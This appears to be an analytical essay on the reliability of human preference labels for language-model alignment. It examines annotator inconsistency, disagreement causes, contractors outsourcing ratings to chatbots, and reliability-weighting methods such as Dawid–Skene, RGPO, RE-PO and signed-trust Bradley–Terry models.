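Across all seven pairs, 78 of the 673 paired ratings (11.6%) were strongly inconsistent in one of these two ways. This figure is fairer than 35.7%, because more than 100 of the 240 "inconsistent" pairs differed in the direction the researchers expected. Even the lower figure depends on the researchers' judgement that the two prompts in a pair are equivalent. Many readers might rate a request to ignore alarms as slightly worse than the prompt it was paired with, but they are unlikely to rate it 100 points worse.

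### Consistency and verdicts on harm

In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the teachers gave harm ratings 13.19 points lower on average than the more consistent half, and the correlation between a teacher's inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. If inconsistent teachers do tend to rate harm lower, their inconsistency won't average out, and counting everyone equally makes the combined verdict more permissive.

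This result uses a different measure of inconsistency from the paired prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated a ratio for each teacher and theme:

inconsistency = variance of the teacher's ratings within the theme / average variance of random sets of that teacher's ratings

A ratio well below 1 means that the teacher rates prompts on the same theme similarly, but those prompts may differ in how harmful they are. To build PluriHarms, Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each of 5,692 starting prompts, ranging from completely benign to unambiguously harmful. They then selected 150 prompts that covered the whole range, with most near the middle.

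Suppose a teacher rates five privacy prompts 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, in exact order of severity, and does the same for every other theme. This teacher's ratio would be close to 1, which Ghafouri and colleagues interpret as a sign of weak or absent preferences. A teacher who rates every privacy prompt at least 80 and every finance prompt at most 20 would look very consistent. The 13-point difference might therefore be partly a difference between people who condemn whole topics and people who judge each request, and the first group could well be stricter.

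Removing inconsistent teachers seems to flip the majority harm verdict for about one prompt in nine, although the headline figure is 18.6%. In the appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five teachers at a time and took a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. The headline figure roughly matches these two counts added together. Some of the 17 changes would probably occur with any half of the teachers, because so many of the prompts are borderline, but the simulation had no randomly chosen half for comparison.

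Developers would have little basis for screening out inconsistent teachers in advance. Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online toxicity tended to give higher harm ratings, and more educated people lower ones, but such traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings and almost none of the differences in consistency. The teachers' ratios varied smoothly and were mostly below 1, so the teachers did not divide into a good group and a bad one.

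### Objections to checking

One objection is that statistical models of noise can already handle unstable answers, for example by giving each teacher a separate error rate. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the types of unstable answer need different treatment, because a non-attitude contains no information about values, while a constructed preference contains some if the wording stays fixed. That seems right in principle, but a developer would need to tell the types apart at scale, and the researchers did it by reading 44 cases. Their other reply, that inconsistency tends towards permissiveness, depends on the doubtful theme measure.

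Errors do not always average out over enough judgements, though the more common view is that they do. In the reactor prompts, the version that mentions ignoring alarms averaged 79.6 and the other 64.7, so the wording raised the group's average by about 15 points. Asking more people would measure that shift more precisely but would not remove it.

Inattention could explain many of the strange scores. Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks and that it varies with content and wording, which suggests that inattention isn't the whole explanation. Still, the person who gave the milder cat story 100 and the graphic one 6 may have misread something.

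Cost is a weaker objection to repeating items. For a task with 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a bill of $5,000. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per teacher, each separated from its original by at least 20 other items. That is enough to detect someone who answers at random, but not to rank careful teachers, because with 20 repeats a teacher whose true self-agreement is 75% will often score anywhere from 65% to 85%.

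Ghafouri and colleagues concede that human preferences, and so these problems, may matter less for the finished model as developers rely more on rewards that a program can check, though people's judgements still shape safety training and personalization. They leave open how common the problems are in other datasets, and whether filtering or down-weighting inconsistent teachers produces a better reward model.

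### What a steady teacher can hide

There is a reason to doubt that filtering would always help. A simple rule is easier to apply consistently than a careful judgement, as these idealized teachers show:

| How the teacher chooses | Same choice when the pair returns | Same choice when the responses swap sides |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 50% | 50% |
| Always the response on the left | 100% | 0% |
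| Weighs real pros and cons, with a 75% leaning | 63% | 63% |
| Always the longer response | 100% | 100% |
| Always the more comforting response | 100% | 100% |
| Always the worse response | 100% | 100% |

Repeating items identifies the teacher who answers at random, and swapping the left and right answers identifies the one who always clicks left. Neither check detects a problem with the last three. A developer who kept only the most consistent teachers would drop the thoughtful one and keep the one who favors longer answers.

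The teacher who picks comforting responses may understand "helpful" differently from the developer. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that the word can mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Each may reliably express a genuine preference, but about something other than what the developer meant to ask. Survey researchers call this difference in interpretation measurement non-invariance. If these teachers disagree, a developer who trains a separate model for each would be treating an ambiguous question as a conflict of values.

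To detect the problem, researchers can test whether particular items work differently in different groups, or interview teachers about how they reach their judgements. Developers can also replace "helpful" with narrower questions about accuracy, completeness and clarity. Even then, the consistency checks and agreement statistics would miss a bias that every teacher shares, such as a preference for longer answers.

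### Why teachers diverge

Zhang and colleagues sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories under four headings: unclear tasks, response style, refusals and errors. Disagreement over one pair of answers could have several causes. Length was the most common, contributing to 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. For example, when someone asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one answer had 356 words and the other had 53. Formatting contributed to 20% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 32% in HelpSteer2, and aesthetic taste to 14% and 22%.

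Underspecified requests contributed to 20% and 22%. In one example, a user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one response, the model introduced itself as a robust and scalable server, while in the other it displayed a command prompt and waited. Both are reasonable readings of the request, and a teacher could consistently prefer either one for years. A clearer request might settle which response is better, but more teachers or better-trained ones wouldn't.

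Assigning causes to disagreements also requires judgement. When three of the researchers independently labelled the same 50 disagreements from each dataset, their kappas were 0.59 and 0.58. That is higher than the teachers' agreement on the original comparisons, though the tasks are too different for a strict comparison. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but length and taste are clearly major causes of disagreement.

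Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) had earlier found more outright mistakes, because they looked in a different place. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, they compared the labels in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset with the scores of eight leading reward models. About 26% of the labels conflicted with the scores of most of the models, and 7% conflicted with the scores of all eight. In one example from that 7%, a user wanted a Christmas present for a dog, and the original teacher preferred the response that suggested asking the dog what it needs to the one that suggested a bed and some toys.

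Three people then judged 160 of the pairs again and explained their answers. Yeh and colleagues identified six sources of unreliability:

- plain mislabelling
- highly subjective requests
- different criteria for a good response
- different thresholds for the same criterion
- harmful suggestions in both responses
- misinformation or irrelevance in both responses

Mislabelling accounted for 64% of the cases in which all eight reward models and most of the new judges rejected the original label, but only 2% of the cases in which the new judges disagreed among themselves. Subjective requests, criteria and thresholds accounted for 94% of those disagreements. In this small sample, at least, disagreement between people was a poor indicator of mislabelling.

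The last two sources on the list come from the design of the task. A teacher shown two answers that both explain how to cheat in an exam may have no preference but still has to pick one. Yeh and colleagues recommended adding a "both are bad" option, much as survey researchers add "I don't know".

They also tested whether cleaning the data helped. They reversed the labels that contradicted all eight reward models and removed pairs in which both responses were likely to be bad. A model trained on the cleaned data won or tied against one trained on the original data on 77 of 100 prompts. This is encouraging, but the 77 include ties, and the judge was another AI model, GPT-4o, so the gain may partly reflect agreement between AI models. The test also provides little evidence about filtering by consistency, because the corrections came from outside judges rather than the teachers' own repeated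 answers.

### Answers that are not the teacher's own

All of these checks assume that the person who submits an answer also formed it. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), published by the technology news site 404 Media on September 22, 2026, reports that this is not always true of the contractors who help train OpenAI's models. Cox spoke to three of them and obtained internal documents. Some of the projects involve more than ten thousand contractors. Part of the work is to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the responses, including for sycophancy.

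One contractor admitted using AI for the work and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the work's "authenticity". Another said that colleagues used AI "all the time" and often lost their jobs for it. Two of the three worked for Mercor, which supplies experts to AI developers. Mercor told Cox that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it removes anyone it confirms has used them. The interviews don't show what share of the ratings came from AI.

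OpenAI's projects rely on other contractors to catch people who use AI to do their work. These reviewers may not use AI detection tools, which their instructions describe as unreliable, or use AI for their own work, even for grammar or translation. They look for repetitive wording, telltale punctuation and suspiciously fast work, and must not tell the people they check which signs they found. These signs are most useful when a task includes written comments. A contractor who asks a chatbot which response is better, waits a few minutes and clicks on its choice leaves far fewer of them.

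Repeated items would not reliably catch that contractor either, because a chatbot can give consistent answers. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) warns that an AI judge can be consistent without being reliable. A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for several companies, told Cox that they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst response. Repeated items would expose the random choices. Someone who always picked the worst response would pass that check, but they would disagree with careful colleagues far more often than expected by chance, which would produce a negative kappa. Contractors who all consulted the same chatbot would agree closely with one another.

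## Estimating each teacher's reliability and weighting the answers

A high rate of agreement between teachers is weak evidence that they are right, but the pattern of who agrees with whom is more informative. If teachers make their mistakes independently, a developer can use that pattern to estimate, without an answer key, how often each of them is right. The methods that do this treat disagreement as noise, assuming that every comparison has a correct answer (the latent preference) and that teachers report it with varying accuracy.

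### What one vote is worth

Suppose a developer knows how reliable three teachers are. An expert who is right 90% of the time picks A, and two novices who are right 60% of the time pick B. Before the vote, A and B were equally likely to be better. If A is better, the chance of these three answers is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If B is better, it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The odds are 4 to 1 for A, so the expert's answer should outweigh the majority's.

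Each vote for A multiplies the odds on A by q / (1 − q), where q is the teacher's reliability, and each vote for B divides them by the same amount. Taking logarithms turns this into a weighted vote:

ln(odds on A) = ln(prior odds) + Σ_(votes for A) ln(q / (1 − q)) − Σ_(votes for B) ln(q / (1 − q))

Each vote thus has a weight of ln(q / (1 − q)), which is 2.20 for the expert and 0.41 for each novice. The expert outweighs the two novices together by 1.39, which is ln 4, and it would take six novices to outvote one expert. A teacher who is right half the time has a weight of zero, and one who is usually wrong has a negative weight, so their answers count as votes for the other option. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) credits Nitzan and Paroush with proving in 1982 that this rule is optimal when teachers err independently and their reliabilities are known.

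If each vote counted for q instead of the logarithm, the novices would win by 1.2 to 0.9. Under that rule, no teacher could ever outvote two others, as long as everyone did better than chance.

### Scoring teachers without an answer key

Developers rarely know these reliabilities, and measuring them directly would require the right answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way around this for medical records, where several doctors may take the same patient's history and write down different things. Applied to comparisons, their method works like this:

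1. Guess the latent preference for each comparison, for instance by majority vote.
2. Score each teacher by how often they match the guesses.
3. Recompute the guesses, weighting each teacher's answers by their score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Suppose the expert and the two novices judge the same 1,000 comparisons. On average, all three agree on 340, the expert disagrees with both novices on 180, and each novice disagrees with the other two teachers on 240. The developer sees only these counts. The expert matches the majority on all but 180 comparisons, so their first score is 82%, and each novice scores 76%. The later guesses are probabilities, so a disputed comparison counts partly for each side.

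| Round | Expert's score | Each novice's score | Chance that the expert is right when alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 76% | 31% |
| 2 | 78% | 70% | 41% |
| 3 | 77% | 67% | 45% |
| 6 | 77% | 64% | 51% |
| Final | 90% | 60% | 80% |

The majority's answer still wins in the early rounds, but its lead shrinks, and in the sixth round the expert's answer overtakes it. The algorithm, which Dawid and Skene described as "slow but sure", then takes a few hundred more rounds to bring the scores close to the true values.

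The method estimates each teacher's reliability from how often each pair agrees. The expert agrees with each novice on 58% of comparisons, while the novices agree with each other on only 52%. If errors are independent and each response is better half the time, the agreement rate a between two teachers with reliabilities q₁ and q₂ satisfies 2a − 1 = (2q₁ − 1)(2q₂ − 1). The three pairs give three equations, enough to solve for the three reliabilities. For the expert, (2q − 1)² = 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64, so q = 0.9.

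But q = 0.1 also solves that equation. An "expert" who is right 10% of the time and "novices" who are right 40% of the time would produce exactly the same counts, like the mirror-image teacher in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. The developer therefore has to assume that most teachers do better than chance. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, warn that with too many adversarial teachers the model "cannot separate the truth from the lies".

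### The confusion matrix

The example gave each teacher a single accuracy, a simplification that *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) calls the one-coin model. Dawid and Skene's full method estimates a confusion matrix for each teacher, with one row for each possible latent preference. For a teacher who may answer A, B or "tie", it might look like this:

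| Latent preference | Answers A | Answers "tie" | Answers B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Tie | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.60 |

This teacher often calls a tie when one option is better but seldom picks the worse option, so an answer of A favours A over B by 12 to 1. A single accuracy figure would not distinguish these two kinds of error.

The guessing step applies Bayes' rule:

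g_i(t) = f(t) · Π_j C_j(t, y_ij) / Σ_s f(s) · Π_j C_j(s, y_ij)

Here g_i(t) is the probability that the latent preference for comparison i is t, and f(t) is the share of comparisons whose latent preference is t. C_j(t, k) is the entry in teacher j's matrix for answer k when the latent preference is t, and y_ij is the answer teacher j gave. The product runs over the teachers who judged comparison i, and s runs over all possible latent preferences.

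The scoring step re-estimates the matrices and shares from the guesses:

C_j(t, k) = Σ_(i: y_ij = k) g_i(t) / Σ_i g_i(t)

f(t) = average of g_i(t) over all comparisons

The sums in the first line cover the comparisons that teacher j judged. Alternating the two steps is an instance of the expectation–maximization (EM) algorithm. No round makes the recorded answers less likely under the model, but the process can settle on a local optimum that isn't the best solution overall.

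Passonneau and Carpenter give an example in which two of three teachers choose category 1, but the model gives that category a probability of only 11%. This is partly because only 20% of items belong to category 1, though the probability would still be only 34% if half did. The teachers' error rates also lower it. The two who chose category 1 also choose it for 40% and 30% of the items that belong to category 2, while the third misses only 10% of the items that belong to category 1.

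A teacher who always clicks the response on the left has identical rows in the matrix, because their answer doesn't depend on the latent preference. Their votes therefore cancel out of the formula, even though they looked perfectly consistent on repeated items.

Estimating separate error rates can recover more correct labels. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compared three ways of combining answers in a simulation with three answers per item. When errors did not depend on the true category and nobody did worse than chance, Dawid–Skene recovered 88.7% of the correct labels, against 85.4% for both a majority vote and a simpler reliability-weighted vote. When errors did depend on the category, Dawid–Skene recovered 88.1% and the other two recovered 79.4%. The weighted vote apparently almost never gave a different answer from the majority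 vote.

### RGPO

Huang, Zong and colleagues (ICML 2026) apply Dawid–Skene to language models in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. Their method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), first estimates a three-by-three matrix for each teacher and labels each comparison with its most probable latent preference. If the label is a tie, RGPO drops the comparison. A teacher's reliability q is the average of the matrix's three diagonal entries, which are the teacher's chances of answering correctly under each of the three possible latent preferences.

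RGPO then decides how much each remaining comparison should count in training. It sets tie votes aside and gives the other teachers vote shares in proportion to q. If P is the resulting share for A, the weight is:

s = 1 + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂(1 − P)

weight = ½ (tanh(s / λ) + 1)

The consistency s is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split, and λ, normally 1, controls how much the weights differ. The weight multiplies the comparison's term in the DPO loss. For five equally reliable teachers, the formula gives:

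| Votes | Consistency s | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| 4–1 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| 5–0 | 1 | 0.88 |

Taken at face value, this correction is mild, since an evenly split comparison still counts for more than half as much as a unanimous one. The vote shares also weight teachers by q rather than by its log-odds. When the expert disagrees with the two novices, Dawid–Skene assigns the expert's answer an 80% probability of being correct, but the weighting step gives the expert only 43% of the vote and so treats the comparison as almost evenly split. RGPO would adopt the expert's answer but give the comparison nearly the lowest possible weight.

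Huang and colleagues tested RGPO on the helpfulness judgements in MultiPref, which has 10,461 comparisons by 227 teachers, and in HelpSteer2. They trained a Llama model and a Qwen model, each with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used DPO and two variants of it, SimPO and IPO, with and without RGPO. The versions without it counted all teachers equally. Two benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, then had an AI judge compare the models' answers with those of older GPT-4 models. These are some of the win rates:

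| Data, model and method | Benchmark | Before training | Without RGPO | With RGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, Llama, DPO | Arena-Hard | 36.9% | 43.7% | 46.6% |
| MultiPref, Llama, IPO | Arena-Hard | 36.9% | 51.9% | 53.1% |
| MultiPref, Qwen, SimPO | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 49.1% | 73.1% | 80.1% |
| MultiPref, Qwen, DPO | Arena-Hard | 74.4% | 78.2% | 77.1% |
| MultiPref, Qwen, IPO | Arena-Hard | 74.4% | 81.3% | 80.9% |
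| HelpSteer2, Qwen, DPO | AlpacaEval 2, raw | 43.3% | 40.3% | 39.8% |
| HelpSteer2, Qwen, IPO | AlpacaEval 2, raw | 43.3% | 40.6% | 40.0% |
| HelpSteer2, Llama, SimPO | Arena-Hard | 36.9% | 6.1% | 26.1% |

RGPO did better in 32 of 36 comparisons, and 15 of the gains were statistically significant. The four losses, all shown here, are small and all involve Qwen. The largest gain came where training with SimPO on HelpSteer2 had sharply lowered Llama's score on Arena-Hard, and RGPO undid only part of that drop. On the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval 2, however, Llama reached 40.3% with RGPO, up from 30.3% before training.

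Some of the smaller gains may be due to chance. When Huang and colleagues varied λ, Llama with DPO scored 44.4% on Arena-Hard at 0.5, 46.6% at 1, 44.3% at 1.5 and 46.2% at 2. There is no obvious reason for the method to work well at 1 and 2 but not at 1.5, so swings of about two points seem to come from chance. This makes the rise from 43.7% to 46.6% hard to rely on by itself.

RGPO also changes which comparisons the model trains on. An equal vote produced ties on 12% of MultiPref, whereas RGPO inferred ties on 29%. Tied comparisons were dropped, so RGPO left 7,424 for training instead of 9,177. Training took about 19% less time, which Huang and colleagues present as a further benefit of the method, but the saving matches the reduction in data.

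Most of the improvement seems to come from the new labels and the dropped ties. Llama scored 45.4% on Arena-Hard with both of these but without the consistency weights. With the weights alone it scored 42.5%, below plain DPO. A much simpler filter, which removed the 4% of answers that teachers had marked as unsure or as guesses, reached 45.2%, though it did worse on AlpacaEval 2. A useful control would drop as many comparisons as RGPO does, choosing those with the closest votes regardless of who cast them. Without it, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from knowing which teachers are reliable.

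### RE-PO

RGPO needs several answers to each comparison, but many datasets have only one. *Users as Annotators* (2025) describes how Khetan and colleagues (2017) combined estimates of each worker's quality with a model that predicts the label from the item itself. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the language model being trained as the predictor, so the model's prediction in effect serves as a second answer to every comparison.

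Let p be the probability that the policy currently gives to the recorded answer, calculated as in DPO, and let η be the reliability of the teacher who gave it. The probability that the answer is correct is then:

w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

This is the log-odds rule with two voters, the teacher and the policy. RE-PO uses w to train the policy on a mixture of the recorded answer and its opposite:

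loss = −[w log p + (1 − w) log(1 − p)]

It also moves η towards the average w of that teacher's answers. In the main experiments η starts at 0.9 and moves a tenth of the way towards the new average in each batch. With η at 0.9, training pushes towards the recorded answer as follows:

| Policy's probability for the recorded answer | w | Push under DPO (1 − p) | Push under RE-PO (w − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
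| 90% | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 2% | 0.16 | 0.98 | 0.14 |

DPO pushes hardest on the answers that are least plausible under the policy, where mistakes are likely. RE-PO gives these answers almost no weight. Whenever η is above one half, w is larger than p, and RE-PO recomputes w for every batch, so the push towards a suspicious answer weakens but doesn't reverse. Cao and colleagues are therefore not quite right that a very low w flips the direction of training.

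One example shows the kind of labeling error RE-PO can detect. A prompt asked for the topic of a text about a South Korean film, as a single number from 1 to 14. The response labeled as better gave the right number and then invented a long series of further problems and solutions, several of them wrong. The other response gave the number and a brief explanation. RE-PO estimated a 3.7% chance that the label was correct.

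Cao and colleagues added RE-PO to four training methods on two models and measured each combination on AlpacaEval 2 with and without a correction for length. RE-PO improved all 16 results. The largest gain was 7.0 percentage points, for example from 28.5% to 35.5% for a Mistral model trained with DPO. Label smoothing, which treats every label as slightly uncertain, did better than RE-PO in three of the 16.

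These main experiments, however, did not weigh teachers against one another, because the data did not record who gave each answer. Cao and colleagues instead treated all the answers as coming from one "virtual annotator" with a single η. They estimated separate reliabilities only on MultiPref, where the length-controlled win rate rose from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama and from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral. They do not report results with one shared η on the same data, so it is unclear how much the individual reliabilities contributed.

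The results also depend on the settings. When η started at 0.99, 0.75 or 0.55 instead of 0.9, the 7-point gain for Mistral shrank to between 2.4 and 2.9 points. When η moved only a hundredth of the way in each batch, the raw win rate fell below that of plain DPO. The method also made training about 11% slower on average.

Cao and colleagues prove that RE-PO's estimate converges to a teacher's true reliability if the policy already matches the true distribution of preferences. This is a strong condition, since such a policy would have little left to learn. They therefore also tested the estimates on a small Qwen model, taking GPT-4o's labels as the truth and adding noise to copies of the data. The estimates followed the true reliability closely, including when one simulated teacher's reliability stayed constant and another's steadily declined. But this kind of noise fits the model's assumptions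 well, so the test doesn't show what happens when a teacher's errors follow a pattern that the policy can learn.

RGPO and RE-PO assign quite different reliabilities to the same 227 people in MultiPref. RGPO's scores average 0.646, whereas most of RE-PO's are close to 1, with a tail of lower ones. The scores differ partly because RGPO also measures how well teachers recognize ties. The methods also model disagreement differently. RE-PO treats the latent preference as probabilistic, so two perfectly reliable teachers can disagree about a close comparison, whereas Dawid–Skene treats it as fixed, so at least one of them has made an error. RE-PO's scores also depend on the initial value of η, and its policy learns from the same answers it checks.

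There is also a limit to what any method can learn from one answer. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) considers a test for whether a label is faithful or reversed, when both are equally likely and the test is given the true score gap d between the responses. Even the best possible test is wrong with probability 1 / (1 + e^|d|). If people would split 60–40 on a pair, the error rate is 40%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. It falls to 12% for a gap of 2 and to 1% for a gap of about 4.6. A single answer can therefore expose a teacher who prefers a plainly absurd response, but it can't reliably expose a careless choice between two decent summaries.

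Luo and colleagues' own method stays within this limit. It gives every comparison a separate weight from 1 (trusted) through ½ (ignored) to 0 (reversed), and it keeps the weight at 1 for any answer that the model contradicts only mildly. When they deliberately reversed 10% to 30% of the labels, the trained model's win rate did not fall as the share grew. The method still relies on most of the labels being right.

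### When teachers share a mistake

All of these estimates depend on teachers making errors independently. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) formally states the Dawid–Skene assumption that, given the true label, the probability of any set of answers is the product of the probabilities of each teacher's answer. Once you know the true label, one teacher's mistake therefore doesn't help predict whether another will make the same one.

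If the two novices in the earlier example start consulting the same chatbot, each may still be right 60% of the time while they agree with each other on 90% of comparisons. The expert still agrees with each of them on 58%. With these rates, the same equations give an estimated reliability of 95% for each novice and only 59% for the expert. When both novices disagree with the expert, the method assigns a 99.6% probability to the novices being right, but they are right in 15% of these cases.

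The verdicts here match a majority vote's and are right 64% of the time, whereas the expert alone would be right 90% of the time. The method treats the novices' shared errors as evidence of skill and assigns near-certainty to the result. With a larger panel it can do worse than a majority vote, because the two apparently reliable novices can outvote several independent teachers.

Teachers can make the same mistakes even without sharing a chatbot. Passonneau and Carpenter describe a project in which people had to mark names in text and tended to miss the same difficult ones. Similarly, if most teachers prefer longer answers, or answers that agree with the user, those who don't will seem unreliable, and the learner will discount the people who could have corrected the bias. AI judges may share even more of their mistakes than human teachers do.

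A developer cannot detect this from the estimates alone, because a group with a shared bias and a group of excellent teachers can produce the same pattern of agreement. Telling them apart requires evidence besides the votes, such as comparisons that specialists have checked carefully.

A related problem is that Dawid–Skene uses the same confusion matrix for all of a teacher's comparisons, however difficult, so a teacher who happens to receive many close calls can look less reliable than one who receives easy ones. Huang and colleagues say RGPO avoids this because it estimates the latent preferences and the reliabilities together. That probably helps, since a disputed comparison counts only partly against each teacher, but RGPO has no term for difficulty. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, criticize Dawid–Skene on similar grounds and add measures of how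 difficult each item is and how easy it is to guess.

### Too few answers and missing names

A reliability score also has to be based on enough answers. Even with an answer key, a teacher who gets 80 out of 100 comparisons right could plausibly have a true accuracy between 72% and 88%, so the right weight for their vote could be anywhere from 0.94 to 1.99. With 16 out of 20 right, the accuracy range is roughly 60% to 95%. A teacher who has answered only three comparisons and matched the guessed answers on all of them would get an infinite weight.

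Passonneau and Carpenter reduce this problem by smoothing, adding a small fraction of an imaginary answer to each count. MultiPref has about 184 answers per teacher on average, but they are unevenly spread. Huang and colleagues found some teachers with reliabilities below 0.4 and concluded that most of them had judged too few comparisons for a stable estimate. These unstable estimates do limited harm in MultiPref because people who gave few answers affect few comparisons. The harm could be much greater on a project with thousands of contractors who each judge only a few comparisons.

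The public HelpSteer2 data does not identify the teachers, so Huang and colleagues used each answer's position in the list as a stand-in. They treated all the first answers as one person's, all the second answers as another's, and so on up to six. They acknowledge that the stand-ins are not real people, but argue that they differ systematically. The stand-ins' estimated reliabilities range from 0.479 to 0.699, and some positions contain higher ratings than others.

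These differences may have little to do with skill. Only some comparisons have enough answers to fill the later positions. If the data's creators sought extra answers mainly for contested comparisons, the later positions would look unreliable no matter who filled them. RGPO's gains on HelpSteer2 may be real, but they are not evidence that it can find the better teachers there.

### What the scores leave out

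The tests of RGPO and RE-PO used AI judges, rather than people, to evaluate the resulting models, and the noise experiment with RE-PO treated GPT-4o's labels as the truth. If a method discards human answers that an AI would also reject, its win rate can rise without the model getting closer to what people want. Cao and colleagues repeated their MultiPref test with a judge from a different company, DeepSeek, and found similar gains. This makes it unlikely that one judge's quirks explain the result, but a preference shared by AI judges still could.

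RGPO's biggest drawback may be the information it loses from the comparisons it drops or discounts. In one, a user asked for good ways to keep food warm, both responses gave sensible tips, and the four teachers split 2–2. In another, a user asked for a story about a battle between two duchies, and each response got two votes, with one tie. Huang and colleagues treat low weights on such comparisons as protection against noise. But their examples of strong agreement include a definition of the Sierpinski triangle and an explanation of the uniform distribution, where facts settle much of the question. Developers now turn to people mainly for questions of taste and tone. This weighting discounts those questions most, even though a split on them may reflect different values rather than mistakes.

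A learner could instead treat disagreement among teachers as something to learn. *FGD-Align* (Pan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) keeps contested comparisons and trains the model to give the two responses similar probabilities. It scores the model partly on how close it stays to 50–50 when people disagree. But the method's initial estimate of what the group thinks gives no weight to answers far enough from the rest.

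## Teachers who are consistently wrong or know only some subjects

A teacher who always picks the worse of two responses tells a learner as much as one who always picks the better, provided the learner reverses the answers. The log-odds rule does this by giving such a teacher a negative weight. Several methods build the same idea into the Bradley–Terry formula, so that the learner estimates the scores and how much to trust each teacher together. A teacher's answers can then be useful even if no one else judged the same comparisons.

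### Trust that can be negative

The change to the formula is small:

P(teacher k picks A over B) = σ(α_k · (r(A) − r(B)))

The trust parameter α_k is a single number for teacher k. If A is 2 points better than B, it has these effects:

| Trust α | Chance that the teacher picks A | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | The answer counts in full |
| 0.5 | 73% | The answer counts for less |
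| 0 | 50% | The answer has no effect |
| −1 | 12% | The answer counts for the other response |

When a teacher with a trust of −1 picks B, training raises A's score, exactly as if a teacher with a trust of 1 had picked A. When a teacher's trust is 0, the formula predicts 50% whatever the scores are, so the teacher's answers can't change the scores.

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, name two earlier models of crowd work that could also reverse a teacher. GLAD (2009) gives each worker a positive, zero or negative level of expertise and estimates the correct labels for a fixed set of items. Crowd-BT (2013) works with comparisons and uses a slightly different formula:

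P(teacher k picks A over B) = q_k · σ(r(A) − r(B)) + (1 − q_k) · σ(r(B) − r(A))

Here q_k is the chance that the teacher reports an ordinary Bradley–Terry choice rather than its opposite. A q of 1 means full trust, ½ means the answers are random, and 0 means they are reversed. The two formulas can be almost indistinguishable on close comparisons and still disagree about obvious ones:

| Gap between A and B | Picks A if α = 0.5 | Picks A if q = 0.8 |
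|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 64% |
| 2 | 73% | 73% |
| 6 | 95% | 80% |

The scaled formula suits a teacher who has trouble telling similar options apart, while Crowd-BT suits one who clicks the wrong button, say, one time in five, no matter how easy the question is.

*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the scaled formula, with trust between −1 and 1, and fits it with an expectation–maximization algorithm. Unlike Crowd-BT, this method doesn't need comparisons with known answers to set its starting values. On 250,249 judgements of which of two people in photographs was older, it put 79.2% of pairs in the right order, compared with 79.0% for the plain Bradley–Terry model. On a smaller set of judgements about which of two passages was harder to read, it scored 69.6%, compared with 68.0% for Bradley–Terry, and Crowd-BT did slightly better than both.

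These gains are tiny, at least for the photographs, but that dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed easy test questions. Shejole and colleagues then added artificial workers who answered at random, always chose the same side or deliberately chose the wrong answer. As these grew to 44% of the workforce, the plain model got much worse and the methods with signed trust held up best. Signed trust therefore seems useful mainly when many of the teachers are bad. It also needs enough answers from each teacher, since its advantage shrank in simulations with few comparisons per worker.

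### Learning the reward and the trust together

Hosseini and colleagues' method, TriTrust-PBRL, applies signed trust to reinforcement learning for simulated robots. A teacher watches two recordings of the robot and says which is better. The method extends PEBBLE, an algorithm that alternates between collecting comparisons, updating the reward model and training the policy. Mistakes do more harm in this loop than in a fixed dataset, because a wrong reward changes how the robot behaves, which changes the recordings teachers see next.

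Each training step updates the trust values and the reward model at the same time. Let Δ be the current score gap between the first recording and the second, and let y be 1 if the teacher picked the first and 0 otherwise. The trust update, before some rescaling, is proportional to:

(y − σ(α_k · Δ)) · Δ

Suppose the first recording is 2 points ahead and trust in the teacher is 0. If the teacher picks the first recording, the result is (1 − 0.5) × 2 = 1 and trust rises; if the teacher picks the second, the result is (0 − 0.5) × 2 = −1 and trust falls. For a teacher who answers at random, these changes cancel on average, and if trust has drifted away from 0, the average change moves it back towards 0. A teacher who keeps picking the lower-scoring recording ends up with negative trust.

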